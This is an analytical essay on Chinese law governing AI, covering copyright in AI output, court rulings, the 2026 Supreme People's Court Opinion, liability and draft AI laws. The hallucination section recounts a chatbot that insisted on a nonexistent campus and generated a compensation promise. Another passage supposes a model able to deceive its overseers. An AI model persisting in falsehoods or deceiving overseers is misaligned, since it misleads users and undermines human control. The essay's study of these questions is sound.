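The Beijing Internet Court decided *Feilin v. Baidu* in 2019. Feilin, a Beijing law firm, had published a statistical report on film-industry lawsuits, and someone reposted it on a Baidu platform without the firm's name. Baidu argued that legal-database software had produced the report, so there was no work to protect. The court had the same software generate a report, compared it with Feilin's, and found Feilin's text different enough to be the firm's own writing. The court awarded Feilin a little over 1,500 yuan.

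The court also discussed the report that the software generated automatically, and lawyers still cite the case for that discussion. The court accepted that the report showed some originality in selecting and analysing data, but held that only a natural person's creation could be a work. The developer had written the software, not the report, and the user had only entered search terms, so neither could sign as author. The court thought it too early to recognise AI as a new legal subject, but it didn't want the report to be free for anyone to take, because the developer and the user had both invested in it. Feilin's own claim did not depend on this discussion, so it is weaker authority than you would expect from how well known it is.

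A court in Shenzhen reached the opposite result for Dreamwriter later in 2019. The program had written a midday stock-market report in August 2018, labeled as its work, and a company called Yingxun copied it the same day. Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* ("A Study of Copyright in AI-Generated Works in China"), calls the judgment the first in China to find that an AI-written text was a work. The court considered both the article's outward form and how it was produced. Dreamwriter wrote the piece in about two minutes without human help, but Tencent's staff had earlier chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that would trigger an article. The court counted those choices as part of the creation, recognized Tencent as the corporate author and awarded it 1,500 yuan.

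This is close to what Xiong had proposed. It works when one company designs the system, supplies its data and publishes the result, but not for general-purpose generators, whose developers don't know what users will ask for.

In *Li v. Liu*, the plaintiff had used such a generator, Stable Diffusion, on 24 February 2023 to make a photograph-like close-up of a young woman at dusk. He chose the model, entered prompts for what the picture should and shouldn't contain, and set parameters. The defendant cropped off his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an online article. The Beijing Internet Court held that the picture was a work of fine art, because the plaintiff had put in intellectual effort from first conception to final selection and his adjustments reflected aesthetic choice and personal judgment. It also held that he was the author, since the law allows only natural persons, companies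 and other organisations to be authors, which excludes the model. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates the court's summary, which records an order to apologise and pay compensation. Neither side appealed.

The Beijing court later put *Li v. Liu* first in a list of eight model cases on AI. Model cases guide judges without binding them, and carry more weight when the Supreme People's Court has also selected them. According to National Law Review, the Supreme People's Court had selected two others on the list, both about people's voices and likenesses, but not *Li v. Liu*.

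In *Lin Chen v. Hangzhou Gaosi*, another court relied on similar grounds to protect an image made with Midjourney, noting that the plaintiff had refined the prompts and generated images repeatedly. Ran and colleagues place these rulings between British law, which gives a computer-generated work to whoever made the necessary arrangements for it, and the practice of the US Copyright Office, which requires a human to control the expression itself. Chinese courts require the user to make personal choices, but not to control the result completely.

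A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, then refused copyright protection for AI-generated pictures in a case filed in 2024. A designer had used Midjourney to make pictures of transparent, butterfly-shaped children's chairs and sued a company that produced similar chairs. The designer couldn't reproduce the pictures or supply original records of how they were made. The court found too little evidence of original human input, held that the pictures were not works and dismissed the claim. It applied much the same test as in *Li v. Liu*, but required proof that the designer's choices had shaped the result. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes this as a wider trend, with courts relatively liberal in 2023 and 2024 and stricter since.

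### From too predictable to too random

The argument against protection has reversed since 2017. Opponents then said that a machine always gave the same answer and so left no room for choice. Generative models can return a different picture each time, even for identical prompts, so critics now say that the user doesn't control which one appears. In both arguments, the machine's contribution separates the human from the expression.

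Li Yang and Xing Hetong (2024), of China University of Political Science and Law, defend copyright protection for AI-generated content in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* ("On the Characterisation of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law"). They compare the user to a photographer, who also relies on a machine to make the image. In their view, the user's selection and arrangement of prompts makes the content original, even if there is randomness in how it is generated.

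Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* ("Copyright Protection for Generative AI Output from the Perspective of Conception"), thinks the comparison with photography fails at the point where the image is made, because a camera mechanically fixes the scene the photographer has framed, while a generator transforms a description in its own way. Zhang would protect a picture only if the user had visualised it beforehand and exercised enough control for that conception to be an effective cause of the result. The user would also have to keep a record of the process as proof. The Zhangjiagang designer would have failed at least the record-keeping requirement, as would many people who make pictures casually and only later find that somebody has copied them.

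Zhang's test still leaves judges to decide how much control is enough. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("Realising the Function of Copyright Law in the Age of AI"), point out that elaborate instructions don't necessarily produce a stable result, so a long prompt doesn't settle the question. A user could write three pages about the cat on the sofa and still leave the program to decide nearly everything visible. Wan and Li also argue that copyright only has to keep the AI industry running normally. They say extra incentives would discourage traditional individual creators and leave it unclear how the AI industry relates to other industries and how copyright law differs from administrative policy.

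Others would leave the output free for anyone to use. Yu Wenwen (2022), in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属* ("Ownership of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law Revisited"), would place it in the public domain, arguing that copyright exists to encourage human authors. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* ("The Conflict Between Copyright in AI Content and the Production of Knowledge"), finds that courts and scholars are leaning towards protection but opposes it, fearing that private rights will reduce the material others can freely use. Cao would protect only compilations, where a person has selected and arranged AI output, and would let others use those under a licence granted by law. This seems workable for an anthology, but it would leave the picture in *Li v. Liu* unprotected.

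### What the Supreme People's Court decided in 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinion on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes in Accordance with the Law"). Five of its 24 articles, Articles 12 to 16, concern intellectual property. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* classes the Opinion as judicial policy, not as a formal judicial interpretation.

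Under the Court's rules for inventions, a natural person who uses AI is the inventor if they make a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. If no natural person made a substantial contribution, there is no patent. ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule* notes that the patent office's guidelines already required inventors to be natural persons. The office had rejected an application in which the American Stephen Thaler named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and his challenge was still before a Beijing court.

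The Court declined to say whether AI output can have copyright at all, although it could have written a parallel rule for authors, since *Li v. Liu* already contained one. Li Jian, who heads the Court's intellectual-property division, told reporters that opinions had differed widely during drafting and that understanding needed to deepen (Meng Yaxu, 2026, *最高法发布重要《意见》：对这两个问题暂不作规定*, "Top Court Issues Important Opinion, Makes No Rule on Two Questions for Now").

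The drafters' further reason, given in their commentary, was that no country had yet made a rule on the question. This is true only in a narrow sense. Britain has had a provision on computer-generated works since 1988, though it long predates generative AI, and Shi listed similar ones in Hong Kong, New Zealand, South Africa and India.

A better reason for treating patents and copyright differently may be how the rights arise. An inventor has to apply for a patent, and an examiner checks the application. Copyright exists from the moment of creation, so a sentence in favour of protection could have immediately created private rights in enormous numbers of pictures and texts. A sentence against it would have undone *Li v. Liu* and, as Wang's remark about evidence implies, pushed users to conceal their use of AI.

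The other gap concerns training, where developers copy protected works to build a model. The drafters recorded two camps, whose arguments An sets out. Supporters of free training compare it to human learning, say that it rarely reproduces the works, and doubt that any developer could find and pay millions of scattered authors. Opponents answer that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the existing exceptions to copyright cover neither. That last point is strong, because the Copyright Law lists its exceptions one by one. Some scholars try to avoid relying on these exceptions by arguing that copyright doesn't apply at all, because a model uses texts as statistical material and not as expression. Ran and colleagues, who write for AI service providers, say that many academic theories converge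 on the view that training is lawful. The drafters saw no such convergence, and no Chinese court had ruled directly on the question when Ran and colleagues wrote.

The Court did regulate output that infringes someone else's copyright. Lower courts had disagreed in two cases over images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. One court held a website liable simply because it generated the images, while the other asked whether the platform was at fault. The Court took the second approach in Article 12 and told judges to match responsibility to each party's control and duty of care. A rights holder must first show that the system generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. It may therefore have to reveal in court what it trained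 on before anyone has decided whether the training was legal.

The two gaps drew some mild criticism. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the Courts to Fasten AI's 'Seat Belt'") (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, listed both among the points where the Opinion could improve. *Guangming Daily* published the article, and the website of the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* reprinted it.

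Concern about AI safety grew alongside the older question of who owns AI output, but did not replace or resolve it. In presenting the Opinion, the Supreme People's Court quoted Xi Jinping on the need for timely measures to prevent loss of control. It also cited the national plan for 2026 to 2030, in which the leadership calls for exploring rules on who owns AI output. Law journals also continued to discuss ownership. The February 2026 issue of *Nanhu Intellectual Property News* (2026), Zhongnan University of Economics and Law's digest of recent research, includes one article proposing "stepped" protection for AI content and another proposing a statutory licence for training.

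For now, the Supreme People's Court plans to guide judges through reference cases and an official question-and-answer service for the courts. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* ("Technology Is No Excuse, and AI Providers Must Bear More Social Responsibility") (Jiang Peishan, 2026) reports that the Court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, endorsed this plan. Until there is a firmer rule, a plaintiff suing over a copied AI picture can cite *Li v. Liu*, the defendant can cite the Zhangjiagang ruling, and the result may depend on whether the plaintiff saved the prompts.

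## Why did robot personhood lose its place to questions of liability and control?

Liu Yanhong, a critic of academic hype who taught criminal law at Southeast University in Nanjing, argued that robot personhood and machine authorship were both false problems. Liu made this argument in *Oriental Law*, the journal that had published Yuan, Guo and Feng. Seven years later the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on harm done with AI, under which only humans and organisations can be liable. Liu's view had prevailed in practice, though probably not because of the article alone.

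### What Liu Yanhong objected to

Liu complained that lawyers called almost any machine AI. Liu reserved the term for autonomous machines, which make choices, and excluded automated ones, which repeat a process. By that standard, the robot that killed a Volkswagen worker in 2015 was ordinary factory equipment, and the accident had no more to do with AI than a tractor injury would. One article in a leading journal had discussed thefts from cash machines as AI crime. Liu objected that this definition would make China a longtime world leader in adopting AI, since it had had cash machines since 1987.

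As a stricter test, Liu borrowed five attributes of an intelligent entity: it communicates, knows itself, knows the outside world, pursues goals and creates. The list comes from Hallevy, an Israeli jurist who thinks robots can be criminally liable, so it was a risky choice for Liu, who disagrees. Today's chatbots can plainly communicate, and they arguably have most of the other attributes.

Liu's argument about the robot Sophia was stronger. Sophia had once told its designer that it wanted to destroy humans, and after Saudi Arabia gave it citizenship, some writers asked whether taking it apart would be murder. Liu called the citizenship a publicity stunt by a country that did not yet let women drive alone, and saw nothing in it for lawyers to study.

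The most serious charge was that jurists had given up doctrine, the connected body of principles that lets lawyers decide new cases consistently, and were offering one-off policy advice instead. For example, personhood might settle who holds the copyright in a robot's poem, but it would raise other questions: whether the robot could sue a developer who took the poem, whether the developer would need the robot's consent to rewrite its program, and whether anyone could still own the robot. Liu also pointed out that the punishments proposed for robots, such as deleting their data, changing their programs or scrapping them, are things repair shops do to devices every day without a conviction.

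Liu argued that AI had not changed the foundations of law, and that the real task was to apply existing rules in new settings, such as working out how technology changes the care people owe each other. In Liu's view, technical standards for developers and users could achieve everything that punishing robots was meant to achieve. Regulators and courts later took a similar approach.

Liu was less convincing about danger. The article dismisses fears of destructive AI as baseless, like the fuss over Sophia, and argues, much as Shi does, that a superior intelligence would never accept rules that today's lawyers had written for it. That is a good argument against laws addressed to the machine, but it doesn't work against laws addressed to the company building it, which can take effect while people are still in charge. Liu favored rules on developers but didn't apply that approach to advanced AI.

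Liu mostly attacked unnamed "scholars", but some of them recognised themselves. Liu Xianquan, who advocated criminal liability for strong AI, replied in the Shanghai journal *Law Science* (法学) in 2020, calling such attacks "pseudo-criticism" (伪批判) in the article's title. Shi's article of December 2019 also answers these attacks, though perhaps not intentionally. Shi agreed that personhood wasn't urgent, but wanted scholars to keep developing the theory so that a future legislature could draw on it. Liu had compared this kind of foresight to drafting laws for aliens. The comparison is unfair because governments and companies were spending heavily to build advanced AI. Liu's point that even scientists couldn't predict when it would arrive is also a reason to prepare early.

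### Responsibility moves to companies

Other jurists were already writing about the people who make AI. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), of Zhengzhou University, argued in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* ("The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response") that AI is a product and does not meet the requirements for a civil subject. They wanted its designers to be liable for harm without proof of fault, and the burden of proof on design defects to be reversed because a victim could hardly establish one. They also proposed adding ethical norms to the standard for a defect to keep AI from "deliberately" harming people, which would make preventing such harm the manufacturer's responsibility.

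Huang Chenchen (2020) made a similar argument about criminal law in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Defective AI Products"). Traditional manufacturers have little control over their goods after sale, but an AI producer can often still reach its products through a central server. Huang therefore extended the producer's duty to remotely disabling or repairing a dangerous product, with possible criminal liability for failing to do so. Control here means being able to switch the product off, which is more practical than most of what the personhood articles offered, though it assumes that the product still responds to the producer's commands.

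In May 2020 the legislature adopted the Civil Code, which governs relations between natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations but does not add AI as a fourth category. A later law could still do so, but until then a court has no basis for treating a robot as a legal subject. The Code does address a more immediate problem by forbidding people to infringe someone's rights in their likeness by forging it with information technology.

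Between 2022 and 2023 the CAC, together with other ministries, brought three sets of rules into force.

| Rule | In force | Whom it makes responsible | Main harms it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies that use algorithms to select, rank or push content | Addiction and overspending, unfair price differences, rigged rankings, harsh scheduling of delivery workers |
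| Provisions on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media) | January 2023 | Service providers above all, with duties for their technical suppliers and users | Fake news, impersonation, faces and voices edited without consent |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of generative services to the public in mainland China | Banned political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, inaccurate output |

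The remedies, like the harms, are practical. The 2022 provisions let users turn off personalised recommendations, and the deep-synthesis provisions require companies to label synthetic media that might mislead the public. The CAC's 2023 measures treat the provider as the producer of the online content its model generates, so a company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the model wrote it.

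Both the 2022 provisions and the deep-synthesis provisions require providers to carry out their *zhuti zeren* (主体责任), usually translated as "primary responsibility". *Zhuti* means "subject", and it is the same word used in the "AI legal subject" that the State Council had asked officials to clarify in 2017. In these provisions, the subject is a company. A regulator who wants a fake video taken down quickly needs someone to contact and, if necessary, fine, and giving AI legal personhood would not have met that need.

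Administrative need therefore probably did more than Liu's criticism to push personhood aside. The same need shaped which dangers the rules covered. All three sets of rules mainly govern what services show people and how they treat them, and none has a provision on AI that its operators can no longer stop. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory's unreleased model.

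### A campus that did not exist

Judges still had to decide how much care to expect of an AI company. A study of 220 Chinese judgments, *涉人工智能案件的审判难点及应对思路* ("Trial Difficulties and Countermeasures of Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence"), found that the duties of developers and users were among the issues still unclear. The Hangzhou Internet Court addressed these duties in a case about a hallucination, false output that a model presents as fact.

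Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) give a full account of the case in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("The First Chinese Tort Suit over a Generative AI 'Hallucination'"). On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the program kept replying that the campus existed, and it generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the program generated an admission of error and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

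He did, although he asked the company for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the promise was binding, and that he had missed a chance to apply and spent money checking the facts because the answer misled him.

The court began with the promise. In Chinese law a promise binds someone only if it is a "declaration of intent", an outward expression of the will to take on a legal obligation. The court held that AI can't make one because it is not a civil subject. It then asked whether the words could count as the company's own declaration, and gave four reasons why they couldn't:

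- AI can't serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative, because it isn't a civil subject.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey any such intention.
- Social convention and business practice gave Liang no reasonable ground for relying on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

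Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented that asking whether AI can make a declaration amounts to asking whether it is a civil subject. The court therefore answered the 2017 question of AI personhood in a few lines, by looking at the existing list of civil subjects. It did not need to consider Guo's driverless cars or Feng's chimpanzee. If it had recognised the chatbot as an electronic person, Liang would have been suing a defendant that had no money.

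The remaining issue was the false information. Liang could avoid having to prove fault only if the chatbot counted as a product, because the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The court classified the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose to test its quality against, that information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that the provider can't adequately foresee or control each answer. On policy grounds, it added that strict liability might hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, warned of a "chilling effect" if courts demanded too much at this stage.

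Under the fault test, the court set out three duties for providers. They must strictly keep out content the law forbids. They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings where major interests are at stake. They must also take the industry's usual measures to make answers more reliable. This company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents before composing an answer. The court found no fault. It also found no proof that Liang had lost anything or that the false answer had affected his application. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

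Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, when the press covered it widely. But according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court decided the case in December 2025 and announced on the 29th that the judgment had taken effect.

The case was easy because nobody was hurt. The court noted that providers owe more care in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship, but CTILS considers it an open question which further safeguards a court would require if a hallucination contributed to a user's death. The duty to follow industry practice is also limited, because a company that lacks a safeguard can still say it met the standard if no other company has that safeguard either.

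### The Supreme People's Court's rules on liability

In 2025, the Supreme People's Court formed a group to draft its Opinion on AI disputes. According to Jiang, the drafters reviewed questions from lower courts, entries in the national case library and foreign law, and consulted companies, academics and government departments. The Court's adjudication committee then examined the text line by line. The Opinion took effect on the day the Court published it.

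The Opinion is a policy document, so it creates no new law, but Zhao explains that it carries considerable practical authority. It guides judges in applying the Civil Code and other statutes. China had no general AI law for the Court to interpret, although scholars had already written drafts of one.

Under Article 3, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless, unless a statute presumes fault or imposes liability without it. In judging carelessness, courts are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried and how far they could spread. They are also to consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage. A judge could use the "technically possible" factor to fault a company for omitting an existing safeguard that no competitor had adopted. Such a finding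 is difficult under the Hangzhou court's test.

The Court chose this default to spare a young industry. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), an interview on state television's news service, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said the biggest dispute during drafting came from people who feared that rules would obstruct technology and industry. Shen himself considered failing to develop the greatest lack of anquan (safety/security). But the adjudication committee also insisted that companies can't take the profits without taking responsibility.

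Article 7 applies notice and removal, a rule from internet law, to content that damages a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The injured person sends the provider their identity and some initial evidence. If the provider then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, it is liable for the harm. Someone who maliciously prompts a model into producing the content is also liable, and the provider may share that liability if it ignores a notice.

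The rule suits websites better than models. A website can delete a defamatory post, but a model may generate the same falsehood tomorrow in different words, so a duty to stop generating it is much more demanding than a duty to delete it. The rule also does little for the first victim, who has to discover the falsehood before anyone is required to act. As a partial remedy, the committee left judges able to hold a provider liable without notice, under a separate article of the Civil Code, where an infringement is as obvious as a red flag. Jiang notes that a court had already held one provider liable over a hallucinated criminal charge.

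Product liability is the main exception to the fault rule, so what counts as a product matters a great deal to victims. The Opinion covers both what counts as an AI product and when one is defective. The Hangzhou court treated general chatbots as services. The 2024 article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability") argues that a product need not be a physical object, that information from an AI system can sometimes be one, and that courts should sort products from services type by type. This seems better than a single rule for all software, because people can reasonably expect a program that calculates drug doses to have passed a test that they wouldn't expect of a homework chatbot, even though both produce information.

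The pedestrian injured by the delivery robot has an easier claim under these rules than under any theory of personhood, because a robot on wheels is clearly a product and its maker can be liable without fault. The pedestrian still has to show that the robot was defective, which is difficult when no engineer can explain why it swerved. The 2024 article proposes that courts presume causation in some cases, but that wouldn't by itself prove that the robot was defective.

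For cars with driver assistance, the Court divides liability among the driver, the maker and the seller according to their responsibility, or equally if their shares can't be determined. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a vehicle defect and a driver's mistake together cause the damage. Shen calls this approach "shared between human and machine", although the machine itself is not liable.

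A court may find that an open-source developer who gave code modules away free, and publicly explained their functions and safety risks, bears no liability, according to the court newspaper's summary *以人为本智能向善* ("People-Centred, Intelligence for Good"). Shen justifies this by arguing that such developers earn nothing and can't control what others do with the code. This is fair for ordinary software, but giving up control of a dangerous model may be what creates the danger, and the developer would then escape liability for the harm because they had given up control. The 2024 article treated a separate open-source defence as unnecessary.

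"Control" in these rules mostly means a company's or user's ability to prevent a particular harm, and judges use it to decide who pays. In a loss of control (shikong), nobody has that ability. Matching liability to control gives companies a reason to keep records and install filters, but it may have the least effect where control has failed completely. A company could argue that it could not have prevented the harm, and the victim would have to show that the company was careless to build or release the system in the first place.

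Criminal law has also come to focus on the people behind AI. The committee added an article to the Opinion on crimes committed with AI. The article gives the example of a driver who installs a device to fool the car's attention monitor and then causes an accident. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly") for January 2026 lists the appeal hearing in what it calls China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over obscene content. Liu Xianquan had expected strong AI to stand trial one day, but prosecutors have so far pursued the operators of AI systems.

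### Has personhood come back?

Robot personhood did not disappear from the journals. The clearest case of its revival is the 2024 article that would make AI a person of limited capacity under guardianship, though its argument differs from those of 2018. Guo had relied on Sophia, a robot seal and a reading of legal history, and Sun had planned for machines that didn't exist. The 2024 article starts from generative systems already in wide use and their progress towards general intelligence. Earlier writers also wanted a status that would let robots hold property and answer for themselves, whereas the 2024 proposal would have a guardian answer for the AI.

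Guardianship would be harder on AI companies than the current rules. Under the Civil Code, guardians are liable for harm their wards do, and proper supervision reduces that liability but does not remove it. The Hangzhou company escaped liability because it had been careful enough. If it had been the chatbot's guardian and Liang had proved that the chatbot wrongfully caused a loss, careful supervision would only have reduced the company's liability. But a legislature that wanted this result could make providers strictly liable, as Ning and Li proposed in 2020, without calling the chatbot a person.

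Opponents of robot personhood, including Li Ling and colleagues, have also continued to publish. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法“主体性”否定* ("The Negation of the 'Subjectivity' of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law"), argues that criminal lawyers can't settle the question using only their own theory without circular reasoning, and turns to cognitive science. Zhen holds that AI simulates only the lower levels of human cognition, the neural and the psychological, and that language connects these to the higher levels. Language is also where chatbots have improved most. The article's identifier is dated 2019, so the article may reflect the first debate more than any response to ChatGPT.

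These few articles show that the question is still respectable, but they don't show that it has regained the place it had in 2018. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods or booking travel on someone's behalf, will be a better test of its standing. By May 2026 the CAC and two other departments had issued an opinion on the use and development of agents, and an intermediate court in Hangzhou had heard a dispute over "traffic hijacking" by an AI agent, according to Merits & Tree's May issue.

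Sun and Guo would have expected such systems to need legal standing, since the systems conclude contracts that no human has read. The reasoning in the Hangzhou judgment could let courts avoid granting it. The court disregarded the chatbot's promise partly because the company hadn't used the chatbot to convey its own intentions. A shop that sets up an agent to quote prices and accept orders does use it that way, and its customers have good reason to rely on the answers. A court could therefore hold the shop to the bargain and treat the agent as a tool, much as Sun's "tool theory" treated court software in 2018. This becomes harder when an agent makes a deal that its owner neither authorised nor could have expected, because the judge then has to choose between the owner and a customer who had no way of knowing the deal was unauthorised.

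## How have legal scholars tried to write safety into a Chinese AI law?

In June 2023 the State Council announced plans for a national AI law, as Ng recounts, and several groups of academics responded by drafting complete laws. A general law could apply to a company while it is still building a dangerous model, whereas courts award damages after something has gone wrong and the CAC's rules cover services already open to the public. The academics' drafts have no legal force, but they are more revealing than most articles on AI risk, because a drafter has to decide who must do what and what happens if they refuse.

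### Four drafts in three years

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first scholarly draft, its Model AI Law, in August 2023. In March 2024, seven experts led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a 96-article text usually called the Scholars' Draft. Jurists at Nanjing University released an "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026, and Zhejiang University presented its own draft that September. By mid-October, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, had covered "expert draft AI Laws" in its Brief #30.

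The first three drafts differ a good deal in how early the state steps in.

| | CASS Model AI Law (2023) | Scholars' Draft (2024) | Nanjing AI Basic Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
| Permission | Permits for activities on a "negative list" | Licences only where other laws or regulations require them (Art. 49); registration of "critical" AI (Art. 53) | Ban on certain uses (Art. 25) |
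| Systems singled out | Foundation models (Art. 43) | "Critical" AI, including large foundation models (Art. 50); general-purpose AI (Art. 77) | "High-risk" activities (Art. 26) |
| Main duties | Yearly "social responsibility report" by a mostly external body | Yearly risk assessment, by the company or a third party (Art. 54) | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users (Arts. 29–36) |

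A negative list names the activities that need a permit and leaves the rest open. It is potentially the strongest safety measure in any of these drafts, because a developer would need approval before starting a listed activity. But its effect depends on what officials list. If they listed medical software but not the training of very large models, the permits would do nothing about frontier risk, meaning severe risk from the most capable general-purpose models.

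The CASS team also wanted a National AI Office, which would keep ministries from writing overlapping rules, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments on the draft. Zhang and colleagues kept the existing ministries in charge of their own fields and added a coordinating mechanism above them. Ministries would probably find this easier to accept, but it works badly for general-purpose models. Article 77 requires developers of such models to report safety tests to "the main oversight department for AI", and Article 59 uses that term for every department with a supervisory role. A model that writes code, answers medical questions and steers robots could fall under several departments, and each could assume another was watching it.

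### A dangerous model under the Scholars' Draft

Under Article 50 of the scholars' draft law, a foundation model is "critical AI" once it reaches a certain level of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use. The company has seven working days to register after officials notify it that its model qualifies. It must then set up a security department, name a responsible person, assess the risks at least once a year and keep an emergency plan. Officials may inspect and test the model at random, commission outside audits and run drills. For a serious breach, they may fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and suspend its business.

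This supervision is extensive, but much of it might not apply to this model. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the threshold, and if scale of use is a necessary part of it, a model that nobody outside the company has used yet would not qualify, however dangerous it was. Article 42 requires a risk assessment to cover bias, effects on the public and on individuals, security risks, ethics review and the adequacy of protective measures. It doesn't specify which security risks to look for, so although a conscientious assessor would include attacks on power grids, a less careful one could cover only data leaks. Article 95 also excludes "AI scientific research activities" from the law, so a company could argue that its unreleased model was still research.

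The company may also assess itself. The CASS team's reviewers, who are mostly external, would be more independent, but a social responsibility report need not involve testing a model for dangerous abilities. One remedy for omissions in a self-assessment is to protect employees who report them. An expert draft updated in 2025 added whistleblower protection and widened the scope of ethics reviews, according to the twentieth issue of AI Safety in China.

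In Article 77, on general-purpose AI, Zhang and colleagues come closest to the concerns of safety researchers. Developers must use "value alignment and other technical means" (value alignment means training a system to act on human values) to make such systems safe and trustworthy. They must also test the systems regularly in light of their capabilities, make them more transparent and report the results. The article's weakness is that it prescribes no consequence for any result. A developer whose tests showed that a model could deceive its overseers would have to report this, but the article doesn't require the developer to stop or the official who receives the report to act.

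The scope of Article 77 is also uncertain, because Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. In 2024 that might have sounded like a future technology, but it now describes an ordinary chatbot. Article 77 comes at the end of a chapter on special uses, after articles on social-media bots, driverless cars and credit scoring, which suggests that the drafters saw general-purpose AI as one more application needing a few extra rules.

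The CASS draft deals more directly with human control than the Scholars' Draft does. As a contributor from Concordia AI noted in DigiChina, its Articles 25 and 50 call for human oversight and technical means of keeping control, including while a system is operating autonomously. The Scholars' Draft includes a general duty to set up human supervision, and its Article 56 says companies "may" interrupt a critical system in an emergency. Companies don't have to show beforehand that the interruption would work, though a drill might reveal that it didn't. The word "controllable" in Article 18 of the Scholars' Draft refers to China's independent control over key technologies.

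They are stricter about everyday decisions. Officials, judges and doctors may use an AI system's decision only as a reference, and anyone significantly affected by an AI decision may demand that the provider redo it with human participation. These articles would keep people in charge where a human already does the job, but an AI agent working overnight on a company's servers has no one in that role.

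### Who would pay, and the exception for open source

The Scholars' Draft would help victims more than the courts now do. For ordinary AI, a provider is liable if it failed to meet its duties under the law. For critical AI, Article 85 reverses the burden of proof, so the provider pays unless it can show that it was not at fault. In the power-grid case, a hospital that lost electricity would not have to find out what the company had neglected. The Supreme People's Court could not make this change itself in 2026, because reversing the burden of proof requires a statute.

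Zhang and colleagues add punitive damages against anyone who knows of a significant safety risk and does nothing, if the circumstances are serious. But a company with an effective compliance system may have its penalties reduced or cancelled if it cooperates, and Article 93 extends this to criminal penalties. This leniency gives companies a reason to build proper internal controls, but it would also reward companies that only document compliance well, unless regulators could tell the difference.

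The largest gap concerns open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Article 90 makes the provider of a foundation model share liability if it failed to act when it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model to build something illegal. The article exempts open-source models, and Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. If the company released its power-grid model as free and open-source, it would escape registration, the yearly assessment and Article 77. General tort law would still apply, but it would require the victims to prove fault.

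Zhang later narrowed this exemption considerably in a May 2025 proposal with He Jiaxin, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised in its twenty-first issue. Only non-profit releases would qualify, and publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would not be enough for it to count as open. Developers would also have to publish risk assessments, build in safeguards against misuse and repair faults that users reported. Many of China's leading open models come from companies with products to sell, so the non-profit condition alone could remove much of the exemption. The duty to repair is less realistic, because a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people delete the old one. The newsletter's writers doubted that some of these measures were possible at present.

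### No legal person in the machine

The Scholars' Draft gives AI no legal standing of its own. It treats AI as a "technology" and places duties on the individuals and organisations that develop, provide or use it. Article 36, which comes closest to the old question of robot personhood, would protect AI-generated content to the extent of the user's contribution, but only a natural person, a legal person or another legal entity could hold the rights. The Nanjing jurists also placed duties on the people and companies around a system. The CASS team treated autonomous operation as a reason for human oversight, whereas Guo had treated it in 2018 as a reason for personhood.

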